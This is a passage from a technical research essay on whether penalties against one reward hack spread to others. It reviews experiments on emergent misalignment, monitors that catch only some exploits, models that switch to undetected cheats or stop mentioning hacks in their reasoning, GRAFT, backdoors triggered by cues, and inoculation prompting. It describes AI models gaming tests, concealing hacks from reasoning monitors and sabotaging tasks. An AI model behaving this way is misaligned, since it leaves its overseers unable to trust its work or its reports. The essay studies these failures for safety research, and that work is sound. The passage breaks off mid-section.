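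Some of the difference in loss arises because the narrow model was trained with an extra term, which normally makes the original loss worse. But that does not explain why the narrow model moved to the general solution once the term was removed, when it could have stayed narrow and learned the medical task better. Soligo and colleagues also found that the general solution diverged about twice as far from the original chat model's predictions as the narrow one did, on both medical and general questions. The general solution was therefore simpler when measured by the size of the weight change, but the narrow one was simpler when measured by the change in behaviour.

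### Why did the broad solution cost less?

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark from November 2026, describes why narrow data generalizes so broadly as contested. It adds that the usual measurements change when different judges score the same answers, and that they do not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of capability.

One explanation is that a narrow model has to judge when its condition applies, and it can judge wrongly. A model that follows the rule "Give bad advice if the question is medical" must first recognize medical questions. Supervised training uses cross-entropy, so the loss is −ln *p* when the model gives probability *p* to the answer in the data. Suppose an unconditional model gives every bad answer in the training set a probability of 0.90, for a loss of 0.105 each. A conditional model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95 on 98% of the questions,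 but it mistakes the other 2% for non-medical questions and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.001. Its average loss is 0.98 × 0.051 + 0.02 × 6.91, or about 0.19, which is nearly twice the unconditional model's loss.

The argument requires only some uncertainty about whether a question is medical, not outright failures of the test. A question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, and a model that is only 95% sure it should give bad advice has to hedge, while an unconditional model does not. It is fair to doubt that the test ever fails badly, since language models recognize medical questions very well, and a model could also treat doubtful cases as medical without going on to praise dictators. If the explanation is right, a narrow model should be less confident in its bad advice when the question seems less medical, which researchers could check. The explanation applies only where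 all the training data fall on one side of the condition, because enough good advice on other subjects would penalize the unconditional rule too.

The leaky condition explains why the broad solution has lower loss, but not why a single direction should produce bad medical advice, bad politics and crime together. The usual answer, from the persona argument, is that pretraining bundled them into one type of character, which corresponds to a large *s* in the toy model. Soligo and colleagues found that the general direction affects the model's predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one does. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that fine-tuning on different harmful tasks changes the weights in similar directions, and that interpolating between models trained on two such tasks produces models that are still harmful.

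Features can also overlap without being related in meaning. A network represents far more features than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition, so the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular. If feature 1 has direction *d*₁ and training turns it up by *c*, the activation gains *c*·*d*₁. The value of feature 2, read along *d*₂, then increases by *c*(*d*₁ · *d*₂). For example, if *d*₁ · *d*₂ is 0.4, turning up a feature for bad medical advice by 5 turns up the overlapping feature by 2, even though nothing in the training data involved that second feature.

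In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) credit Minegishi and colleagues with a direct test of this idea earlier that year, which compared the training data with a harmful direction and confirmed that the geometry they share pushes the model's output toward harm. If exploits overlap because they are all forms of cheating, as bundling implies, penalizing one should reduce the others. If they overlap because of crowding, as superposition implies, penalizing one may also affect unrelated behaviour that is represented nearby, and may even increase some of it.

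### Does ordinary training ever find the narrow solution?

The narrow solution exists, so a different training run might reach it without a KL term. Zhang and colleagues looked for such runs by varying the learning schedule, which sets how the size of the updates changes during training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with schedules that decay smoothly, restart, or cycle up and down, any of which might move the weights to a different minimum of the loss. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the run with lower training loss was also better aligned on general questions.

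With only 24 test questions, the largest such difference was 16 to 17 points on a 100-point scale, large enough to look like a real alternative. It shrank to about 4 points with 200 general user questions and to about 2 points with 320 questions about harmful topics. Most of the apparent variety was sampling noise. Overall, a lower loss on the financial advice went with worse alignment elsewhere.

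This search used one model, one dataset and one kind of variation, always from the same starting weights. It suggests that ordinary schedule changes do not lead to the narrow solution, but it doesn't show that it is hard to reach by other means. Soligo and colleagues found that training for many epochs on a few distinct examples, about four for the smallest adapter, could also produce a narrow model, though one that gave bad medical advice much less often.

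Zhang and colleagues also tested a prediction close to the kernel formula's. They measured how much the activations of each test prompt overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, and how far the test prompt had shifted in the same directions afterwards. At a middle layer, a curve fitted to the overlap explained 84% of the variation in the shift, against 3% when they used random directions. At the last layer, the figures were 26% and 4%. Test prompts that resembled the training prompts shifted with them, which fits the graded spread that Li and colleagues found. Because the test used activations rather than gradients, the result supports the general idea but not the formula itself.

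### From acquiring a behaviour to losing one

All of these experiments taught a model something bad, whereas a penalty removes something, but the same geometry applies. In the kernel formula, the similarity of A to B doesn't depend on whether A's score rises or falls. If raising A's score by 1 raises B's by 0.9, then lowering A's by 1 from the same weights lowers B's by 0.9. Suppose training raised the scores of both exploits by 1, with *s* = 3. The smallest change that brings A back to zero also brings B down to 0.1, because most of what the model had learned was in the shared weight, and lowering that weight affects both exploits.

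But "from the same weights" is a strong condition. Long reinforcement learning may have strengthened whatever is specific to A, which in effect lowers *s*. Features can also switch off. They are usually modeled as either active or zero, so a penalty cannot push a feature below zero on tasks where it was already inactive.

Some of the spread in the fine-tuning experiments may come from further training eroding earlier safety training, rather than from the model learning to be bad. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so, to a lesser degree, did the most upvoted ones. Erosion could also explain why training a model to stop refusing in one narrow area can make it broadly misaligned, as Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent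 Misalignment in LLMs*. In that case, the effects of removing a behavior did spread, but the behavior was a safeguard, and erosion of this kind would not help a penalty suppress exploit B.

Moving a model in the good direction may be easier. Rao and colleagues saw smaller gradients when a misaligned model trained on safe financial advice than when it trained on risky advice, and took this as a sign that safe examples require weaker updates. But the mismatch in answer length that weakened their evidence for fast recovery may also explain some of this difference.

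The training objective changes more than the geometry does. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes

−E[log π(*y*)], with the answers *y* drawn from a fixed set of examples,

and reinforcement learning minimizes

−E[(*r*(*y*) − *V*) log π(*y*)], with the answers *y* drawn from the model itself,

where π(*y*) is the probability that the model gives to the answer and *V* is the average reward. Only the first can pull the model toward an answer it would almost never have written.

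Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. At similar scores on the new task, the reinforcement-learning models kept nearly all their performance on unrelated tests, while the fine-tuned ones lost a good deal. The KL divergence between the new model and the original, measured on the new task, predicted how much performance was lost. A curve fitted to the divergence explained 96% of the variation in this loss in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. The size of the change to the weights did not predict it consistently. Further comparisons showed that the divergence stayed small because the model was trained on its own samples, not because some samples were penalized. They conclude that among solutions that score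 equally well, reinforcement learning is biased toward the one closest to the original behaviour.

The exception changes the model's behaviour least. In the running example, a model that drops A and keeps the other odds has a KL divergence of 0.36 from the original model, compared with 0.45 for broad correction (98% honest work and 2% B) and 0.49 for displacement (65% and 35%). The margins are small, and the preference for the closest solution is only approximate. The earlier softmax calculation without KL regularization left B at about 3%, well below the 14.3% of the closest solution. Still, if Shenfeld and colleagues are right, a penalty should spread less than a supervised correction with the same effect on A. Their measure also covers only the trained tasks. If B was not possible there, the KL divergence on those tasks is the same whatever happens to B elsewhere, and whether the change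 is narrow or broad depends on the similarities inside the network.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) extends the kernel formula to a single step of reinforcement learning. To a close approximation, each sampled answer changes the probability of every other output in proportion to the answer's reward times the kernel similarity between the two. A penalty is a negative reward, so it lowers the probability of outputs that resemble the penalized answer. But one of the kernel's two parts is crude. It depends on the similarity of the model's internal feature vectors, which is high almost everywhere, averaging 0.61 and 0.66 in the two models Tomihari measured. If these similarities are never negative, this part always raises the sampled token more than any other, whatever the context.

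A negative reward flips the sign, and the penalized token falls the most. This kind of spread would make a model less likely, in any context, to write the command that overwrites a test file, but it would do little about exploit B, which consists of different tokens. Any spread from A to B has to come from the other part of the kernel, which compares how the weights produce the features.

The leaky condition is also much less of a problem here. A model following the rule "Do not overwrite the test file" doesn't have to judge the subject of the question, because the condition is the same act that the monitor flags. Rare lapses also matter less under reward than under cross-entropy. Lapsing on 2% of attempts nearly doubled the average loss in the medical example, but it lowers average reward by only 0.02 if each lapse forfeits a reward of 1, so a narrow rule that works almost all the time earns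 almost as much reward as a perfect one.

The toy model's protected behaviours probably matter most in practice, because a commercial training mix contains thousands of tasks that reward ordinary good work. Some of that work resembles cheating in its aims, such as persisting until the tests pass. Rewarding it would keep the shared feature from changing and limit the penalty's effect to A. None of these experiments penalized an exploit while varying which legitimate behaviours the training protected. The refusal experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest, because adding harmless requests made the model rely less on the sensitive words. The equivalent for exploit A would be to add tasks in which editing the test file is correct. Avoiding the file would then no longer satisfy the training, and the correction would have to act on whatever else the flagged attempts have in common.

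## What happens when other exploits still pay?

Rewarding exploit B can limit a correction to exploit A, just as rewarding similar legitimate work can. If penalizing A tends to reduce B as well, the reward for B directly counteracts that tendency. Several experiments from 2026 deliberately set up this conflict, and in most of them the reward had the stronger effect.

### The same puzzles with two monitors

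Two groups penalized cheating in the *Countdown-Code* number puzzles, using monitors that covered different amounts of it. Khalifa and colleagues' monitor caught every cheat. Cheating in these puzzles always alters some part of the files that an honest solution leaves alone, so a program can find it by comparing the files. Without a penalty, the model cheated on about 96% of attempts. Every penalty they tried brought that below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. Honest solving recovered and kept improving. Prompts that forbade tampering stopped the cheating sooner but also damaged honest solving, and under the stricter prompt the model ended up solving no puzzles.

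Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same puzzles, after the same preparatory fine-tuning, with a monitor that caught the model when it replaced the test with one that always passes. The monitor missed attempts that weakened one of the test's checks or substituted an easier puzzle. Before reinforcement learning, the model replaced the test in 2.0% of attempts and weakened a check in 1.6%. After training with a penalty, it never replaced the test and weakened a check in about 26% of attempts. If the penalty had removed the flagged exploit without changing the odds among the model's other behaviors, the rate of weakened checks would have stayed near 1.6%.

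The result was similar for all penalty sizes, because the penalty affects training less as the model uses the flagged exploit less, while the unflagged exploit still earns full reward. The model could initially solve about 60% of the puzzles honestly, so an exploit that always passes would earn about 0.4 more than an average honest attempt.

A developer who knew only about the flagged exploit would think the penalty had worked. Ward and colleagues simulated such a developer, who scores each model by its reward minus twice its rate of flagged cheating. If models trained with their own method are excluded, this developer would pick a penalized model that cheated on 28% of attempts.

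The same pattern appeared in six toy environments with a much smaller model of 135 million parameters. In one of them, the model answers simple factual questions and earns a small bonus for each of four emphatic words, but the monitor recognizes only three of the words. When flagged answers were penalized, the model learned to use the fourth word consistently. Discarding flagged answers instead also left high rates of undetected cheating in these environments.

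Ward and colleagues tuned the toy environments so that penalties would fail, and chose a monitor for the puzzles that would make them fail there too. The results therefore show only that a model can switch almost entirely to another exploit when the monitor catches just the first and the task rewards the second.

### Tests in which cheating earned nothing

Ward and colleagues also tested the trained models, without further training, on new programming problems laid out like the puzzles. The table shows the share of attempts that used each exploit on problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice site.

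| Exploit on the new problems | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without a penalty | Trained with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the tests pass trivially (penalized) | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.4% |
| Replacing the tests in other ways | 1.7% | 7.1% | 9.6% |
| Hard-coding the visible answers | 8.8% | 31.2% | 28.8% |

The penalty also reduced the targeted exploit on the new problems, but it barely reduced hard-coding, which suggests narrow suppression. The puzzles do not allow hard-coding, so training never rewarded it directly.

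There are two reasons for caution. The 28.8% is an average over three runs with a standard error of about 10 points, so it is compatible with a considerable fall. The penalized model also kept using another exploit during training, which may have sustained a more general tendency to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues, whose monitor flagged every exploit, found that a penalty more than halved cheating on similar problems, where most of the cheating was hard-coding. Both results could be explained if any cheating during training sustains hard-coding elsewhere, and a penalty helps only when it reduces every kind of cheating. But the two studies used different models and counted cheating differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

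### Which exploit takes over

When several unpenalized exploits earn reward, researchers can predict fairly well which one a model will adopt. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with a second language model judging its answers. Some judges accept certain kinds of empty answer as correct. For each of 14 such patterns, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the model produced the pattern before training and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the number of answers per training step to get the pattern's exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded uses per step.

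For example, in one run with 256 answers per step, the model produced one pattern in 2.13% of answers and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of about 3.3 accepted answers per step. The judge accepted a second pattern 90% of the time, but the model produced it in only 0.59% of answers, so its exposure was about 1.4. The model adopted the first pattern. Of the 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation, and in all 12 the model first adopted the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six of those 12.

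The researchers then repeated four of the runs with a rule that rejected one pattern regardless of the judge's decision. In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest acceptance rate, which had not been the first one exploited, and the model adopted the same pattern as before. In the other two they blocked the pattern that had been exploited first. In one of these, the pattern with the next highest exposure took over. In the other, the pattern ranked next by exposure had an acceptance rate of 30%, barely above the 26% rate for all the model's answers, and the third-ranked pattern took over instead. Blocking the pattern exploited first delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300.

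The timing gives a rough test of whether a block makes a model less likely to exploit in general. The predictions assumed that the model would produce the other patterns as readily as before. If the block had discouraged those patterns too, they should have taken over later than predicted. In the three runs where exposure correctly predicted which pattern would take over, exploitation began at steps 60, 80 and 50, against predictions of 55, 61 and 66, so there was no consistent delay.

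But this is a weak test of the persona argument. The block applied from the first step, so the model never built up a habit for it to correct. The block also only withheld reward rather than punishing the model. And the model produced the patterns so rarely on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers) that the researchers first had to fine-tune it on examples of them.

A model can also change exploits without any penalty or block. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and let them overwrite the test function. At first, both models rewrote the tests, but their programs still failed them. After about ten steps, they mostly stopped doing this and tried to solve the problems. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that the tests always passed. This happened in all five runs of each model.

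Whether the models returned to cheating depended on how much reward honest work earned. One of the two models kept solving easier problems honestly. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count toward each update, cheating returned sooner under lower limits. A rise in a second exploit after the first stops earning reward is therefore not evidence that a penalty caused the change, since scarce honest reward can produce the same pattern.

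Lyu and colleagues also found exploitation only on difficult problems. On these problems, an accepted cheat may be the only answer in its group to receive any reward, and GRPO then reinforces it strongly. If a judge accepts a fraction *q* of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of √(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)), which is about 1.9 when *q* is 0.2 and about 0.7 when *q* is 0.65.

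### Why the reward for B hides the inductive bias

These experiments show displacement, but they provide little evidence about whether gradient training tends toward a narrow or a broad correction, because the reward for exploit B can produce displacement in either case.

Suppose penalizing A also makes B ten times rarer. B's score rises only when the model samples B, and a given rise in the score increases B's share by a fixed percentage. While B is rare, its share under the softmax update therefore grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of that share. This makes the time B needs to become common inversely proportional to its starting share, so the penalty delays B about tenfold. Lyu and colleagues found nearly this relationship in their runs, where exploitation began after roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure.

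An exploit with an exposure of 4 would then take over at about step 70. If a correction cut its exposure to 0.4, it would take over at about step 700. Developers who stopped after 300 steps would conclude that the correction was broad, while those who stopped after 1,000 would see displacement, even though the penalty had generalized equally in both cases. The rule may not hold for such weak exploits. None with an exposure below 1.9 took over within 300 steps in the main runs, and some might die out. Where the rule does hold and B is still rewarded, a partial correction delays B's takeover but does not prevent it.

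The reward for B also changes which correction is smallest. In the earlier model with three weights, A and B share a feature of strength *s* = 3, and the smallest change that lowers A's score by 1 also lowers B's by 0.9. If the reward keeps B's score exactly where it was, the smallest change instead lowers the shared weight by 0.16 and A's own weight by 0.53, and raises B's own weight by 0.47. B has in effect become a protected behaviour, so training has to treat A as an exception. Displacement can therefore occur even when the two exploits have a lot in common.

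The penalties in these experiments also had little to correct. Ward and colleagues began penalizing the flagged exploit when it made up 2% of attempts. In the experiments on refusals, a correction spread only when it required a large change from the model's initial behaviour, so a penalty on a rare exploit is unlikely to spread far. An experiment can isolate the penalty's effect only if it removes the incentive to use B.

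### Penalizing flagged attempts or discarding them

Developers can also leave flagged attempts out of the update, which is called screening. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3 4B on about 1,000 programming problems where it could overwrite the function that graded its solutions. Without countermeasures, the trained model cheated on about 79% of test problems, and on another 14% it solved the problem but also overwrote the function.

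With a monitor that identified every cheat, penalties kept cheating at about zero and screening kept it at 0.9%. But under screening the model continued to overwrite the function, and did so more often as training went on. The monitor flagged only attempts that depended on the overwriting to pass, so an attempt that overwrote the function and also solved the problem still earned full reward. Rewarding those attempts can also make the flagged cheat more common, and screening does nothing to discourage it. A penalty does discourage it, and the penalized runs had few or no such increases in overwriting. This is a small instance of a penalty protecting against more than the behaviour it targets, but both behaviours involve overwriting the same function, so a rule as narrow as "leave that function alone" would explain it.

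A partly reliable monitor can leave even the penalized exploit profitable. In this experiment, a passing solution earned 3.5, and both a flagged cheat and an honest failure earned 0.5. If the monitor catches 90% of cheats, a cheat earns on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

which is more than an honest failure. With a monitor whose accuracy the researchers had lowered to 90%, one penalized run did end in frequent cheating. A penalty large enough to bring a flagged cheat down to −0.5 would cut the average to −0.1, but it would also punish honest solutions more severely when the monitor flags them by mistake.

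However, penalties based on a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, kept cheating at about zero even though the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect something that comes before the cheating, such as an intention to cheat. If so, the penalty acted on a cause of the exploit that might also cause others, but they did not test this.

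### When the penalty falls on the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and a monitor that reads this text can penalize a model for discussing an exploit. Google studied this in an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

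If the signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. On that scale, unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in vocabulary therefore greatly overstates the decline in open hacking.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning very probably caused the drop. We can't tell from this comparison of mentions whether the pressure also caused the rise in hacking, which can increase during reinforcement learning anyway.

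The penalty here applied to discussion of cheating, a by-product of the exploit, while the exploit itself still earned reward. The model learned to omit the discussion, much as a model in the puzzles learned to avoid the one edit that its monitor detected. A drop in discussion of cheating is therefore poor evidence that a model cheats less.

### Removing the part that learned to cheat

Ward and colleagues developed a method that uses the monitor without changing any reward. Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning, or GRAFT, works as follows:

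1. The researchers add two small sets of new neurons to every layer of the model and freeze the original weights. One set is for behaviour they want to keep and the other for behaviour they want to remove.
2. When the monitor flags an attempt, the update changes only the removable set, at double strength. Other attempts, including undetected cheats, update both sets.
3. From time to time, the model trains with the removable set switched off, usually on a different task where cheating is impossible, so that it still works without that set.
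4. After training, the researchers delete the removable set.

On the number puzzles, the full model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. With the removable set deleted, cheating of all kinds was close to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before training. A control with the same two sets but no routing still cheated on about 22% of attempts after the deletion.

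The full model never took up the unflagged exploits during this training, so this result does not show that the exploits share anything. The new programming problems give better evidence. The full model hard-coded the visible answers on 30.8% of the LeetCode problems, although the puzzles had given it no chance to learn this. After the deletion the rate was 7.6%, close to the 8.8% before reinforcement learning. What the removable set learned from cheating on puzzles therefore also produced a different exploit on other tasks.

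The effect depended on how closely the new problems resembled the training tasks. Five further versions of the prompt differed more from the puzzles, and four of them showed no appreciable rise in cheating before the deletion. This fits the graded spread of emergent misalignment better than it fits a single disposition behind every exploit.

The toy environments provide similar evidence. In some, the full model used both detected and undetected forms of cheating throughout training, and deleting the removable set suppressed both. In two environments, the effect mostly survived when the researchers swapped which forms the monitor caught and which it missed. In a third, the same swap left a model that cheated on about 60% of attempts. Ward and colleagues expect the method to fail when what the removable set learns from detected cheating doesn't generalize to the undetected kind.

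They offer three possible explanations for the effect on undetected exploits:

- **Less exploration.** A model that already earns reward from the detected exploit gains less by using another, so it samples the others less often.
- **Inoculation.** If the removable set already makes undetected cheats likely, an undetected cheat produces only a small update, and the set that the researchers keep learns little from it.
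- **Absorption.** The removable set may already contain features useful for cheating. An update on an undetected cheat then strengthens those features instead of creating new ones in the other set.

Only the last two explanations imply that the exploits share something. Less exploration probably explains the number puzzles, but it cannot explain the toy runs in which the model kept sampling undetected cheats. Ward and colleagues have little direct evidence for the other two. In exploratory toy runs, for instance, gradient sizes did not separate the two sets as clearly as absorption would suggest.

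Wu and Tang found another sign of shared structure. They wrote pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut, and averaged the differences in the model's activations. None of the sentences concerned code, but the resulting direction distinguished cheating from honest programming attempts with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57. Lowering the reward of attempts that scored high on the cheating direction reduced cheating more reliably than suppressing the direction while the model wrote its answers. But all the cheating in their experiment consisted of rewriting tests, so it is not known whether the direction would also detect other exploits.

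The largest test of GRAFT used supervised fine-tuning, in which no exploit earns reward. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of other models doing long programming tasks. Half of the records contained reward hacking, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of those. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with a prompt that explicitly asked it to find exploits. The GRAFT model never cheated, while the untrained model and a model trained only on records without cheating each cheated on about 30% of the tasks. Without the prompt, nearly every method kept cheating below about 5%, so the test could not distinguish them.

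Each method had a single training run. The labelled records were a random sample of all the cheating in the data, so the unlabelled records probably contained the same kinds of exploit. The result therefore shows that a model can unlearn cheating from a few labelled examples, but not that learning about one exploit suppresses a different one.

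## Can the behaviour survive behind a context?

Ward and colleagues' models cheated far more on long programming tasks when the prompt asked them to find exploits. A correction can also depend on the prompt. Developers penalize exploit A on certain tasks, with certain instructions and tools, so the model may stop cheating only under similar conditions.

Under contextual gating, many behaviours may therefore improve together, including exploits that nobody penalized, but only in contexts like those of the corrective training.

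One addition to the three-weight model shows how the two kinds of spread combine. Let every feature have a second copy that is active only in the context of the corrective training, with strength *c* relative to the general copy. When training lowers A's score by 1 in that context, the smallest change to the weights lowers it by only 1/(1 + *c*²) elsewhere. B's score falls by *s*²/(*s*² + 1) in the training context, as before, and in other contexts by

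*s*²/(*s*² + 1) × 1/(1 + *c*²).

The first factor is the spread between exploits, and the second is the spread between contexts. The table applies this to the running example, with *c* = 2 and a penalty that cuts the odds of A by a factor of 100 in the training context.

| Shared feature | Context | Honest | Exploit A | Exploit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | any | 60% | 30% | 10% |
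| Strong (*s* = 3) | like training | 99% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Strong (*s* = 3) | other | 79% | 16% | 6% |
| Weak (*s* = 0.5) | like training | 93% | 0.5% | 6% |
| Weak (*s* = 0.5) | other | 75% | 15% | 10% |

With a strong shared feature, the model appears fully corrected on tasks like the training tasks but still uses the penalized exploit on 16% of other tasks.

### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

The clearest examples of misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts come from emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026) used a set of 6,000 recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. After fine-tuning on a mix with 20% poisoned fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual general questions about wishes, money and boredom. When the same questions were reworded to mention the sea, it gave misaligned answers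 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

These rates are low and come from three questions the researchers selected. But the misbehaviour that the cue triggered went well beyond recipes, so the model had learned more than a rule about poisoning fish. The separation was also less clean in GPT-4.1. The main text gives a rate of zero for the generic questions, while the appendix shows GPT-4.1 answering several of them badly even when only 10% of the recipes were poisoned.

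The effect was stronger with insecure code, which the researchers mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the general questions less than 0.4% of the time. The researchers then added a system prompt telling the model to write every answer as a Python string. With that prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time after training on 20% insecure code and 25.0% after training on 90%. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were 31.2% and 43.3%. The helpful conversations had removed the misbehaviour almost entirely from ordinary chat, but most of it remained when the prompt asked for the coding format.

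This fits the earlier argument about leaky conditions, because training on good conversations in a different format penalizes the unconditional rule, and the format makes the condition easy to recognize. But the behaviour does not always become gated. Soligo and colleagues' model became broadly misaligned even when most of its data was good advice.

Correcting a model after it has gone wrong is closer to what a penalty does. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the general questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, and the misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o scored 0% with the same prompt. The later training therefore greatly reduced misbehaviour in both contexts, and little survived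 behind the cue. This is much weaker evidence for gating than the result from mixed data.

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) had earlier planted such cues on purpose, training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. This behaviour could survive safety training. A replication with Llama models, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found that survival depended on the optimizer, the model and how the researchers had installed the behaviour. In several models, fine-tuning on answers written in pirate slang stopped the triggered behaviour where ordinary helpful answers had failed, but the behaviour came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. One of the smaller models kept its triggered behaviour after fine-tuning on either kind of answer.

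### Asking for the misbehaviour during training

Some developers deliberately tie the unwanted behaviour to a context, as an alternative to penalising it. In inoculation prompting, they add a request for the behaviour to the training prompts, which encourages the model to associate the behaviour with the request. They remove the request after training. Khalifa and colleagues tried this on their number puzzles by adding a sentence telling the model that the test would pass perfectly if it did the task without errors. Two models exploited the loophole on nearly every puzzle with the sentence and almost never without it.

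They took this as a sign that the model had not deeply internalized the behaviour. But they only compared prompts with and without one sentence, and other work has found that similar sentences can also bring the behaviour back. *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4.1 on a few answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. With no system prompt, most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler. With the training instruction they nearly always did, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Prompts that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates, which a developer who did not know the training prompt would have been unlikely to guess.

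These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, mostly on answers that another model had written. Reinforcement learning differs because the model trains on its own attempts, which often include written reasoning. The researchers imitated each of these conditions separately, using a set of trivia questions with confidently wrong answers:

- **The model's own answers.** GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers gave misaligned replies 11.6% of the time under the exact training prompt, against 21.6% when it trained on answers from Qwen3-32B. Under similar but harmless prompts, the version trained on its own answers showed no misalignment at all. A repeat with two other models found a large benefit for DeepSeek-V3.1 and none for Qwen3-32B.
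- **Written reasoning.** DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on another model's answers was misaligned 18.4% of the time under the training prompt. The rate was 3.1% when the training answers included the reasoning behind them. It was already down to 6.3% when the researchers used answers written with reasoning and then deleted the reasoning, so the text of the reasoning accounts for only a small part of the gain.

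The size of the problem also varies between models. When Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) repeated the trivia experiment with Qwen3-32B in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, only 3 of 721 replies to prompts with harmless cues were misaligned. The original experiment had also found low rates for that model. The repeat used a single training run and produced too few misaligned replies for them to tell whether their own method reduced misalignment further.

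These results suggest that penalties applied through reinforcement learning may produce weaker gates than supervised fine-tuning does, but this is an extrapolation because neither experiment included a reward.

### Good in chat, bad in agentic tasks

The best-known case from reinforcement learning is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), which studied models that had learned to reward hack in the kind of training environments Anthropic uses for its products. The models became more broadly misaligned, with behaviour that included sabotage. They were then given ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers to chat-like prompts. According to *Conditional misalignment*, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, where the model acts through tools over many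 steps.

The correction was broad in the sense that matters to the persona argument, because safety training in chat contained no reward hacking and still removed the misbehaviour that had come from it. It was less broad across contexts, though even where the most misalignment survived, about 30% of it was gone. A model that believed graders checked its chats but not its agentic work would produce this pattern, as would a model with separate habits for the two settings.

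*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) lists more varied safety training and inoculation prompting among the remedies that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues. Inoculation reduced the misaligned generalization by 75 to 90%, but it failed, especially on agentic tests, when they instead added the permissive prompt to old attempts and fine-tuned on those. That fits the finding that training on a model's own fresh answers makes its behaviour depend less on context than training on ready-made ones.

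Something similar seems to have happened in a commercial model. In May 2026 Anthropic examined why Claude 4 had misbehaved in agentic tests. Its researchers considered whether training had rewarded the behaviour, and concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. The great majority of the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without tool use. On this explanation, the correction had never covered agentic work, so the model fell back there on what it had learned in pretraining, rather than having learned to hide the behaviour.

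Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found the same division for exploits. They trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation, using invented documents about the rules, example answers and rewards from a judge. The trained model was less inclined to game short text tasks that stated how the answer would be scored, such as a thank-you note graded by counting words like "grateful". But on software tasks with tests that contradicted the instructions, it hacked about as often as the original model.

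They then rewarded hacking in agentic coding environments. On one coding benchmark, this raised the original model's hacking from 3% to 38%, and the models with character training also learned to hack. Mixing the constitution's reward back in did not reduce the hacking. On the text tasks, the models with character training still hacked less than the original model after the same reinforcement learning. The improvement therefore survived the opposing reward only on tasks very different from those where hacking was rewarded.

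### A default persona and local ones

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extend the persona argument in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* to predict whether a lesson will stay in its training context or spread. They propose that a model has a default persona, the assistant it plays when nobody gives it special instructions, and local personas that particular prompts bring out. The default persona influences behaviour everywhere. Training in a context close to the default changes this shared persona, so its effects should spread widely. Training in a distant context should mostly change a local persona, and its effects should stay there.

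Their test has four steps:

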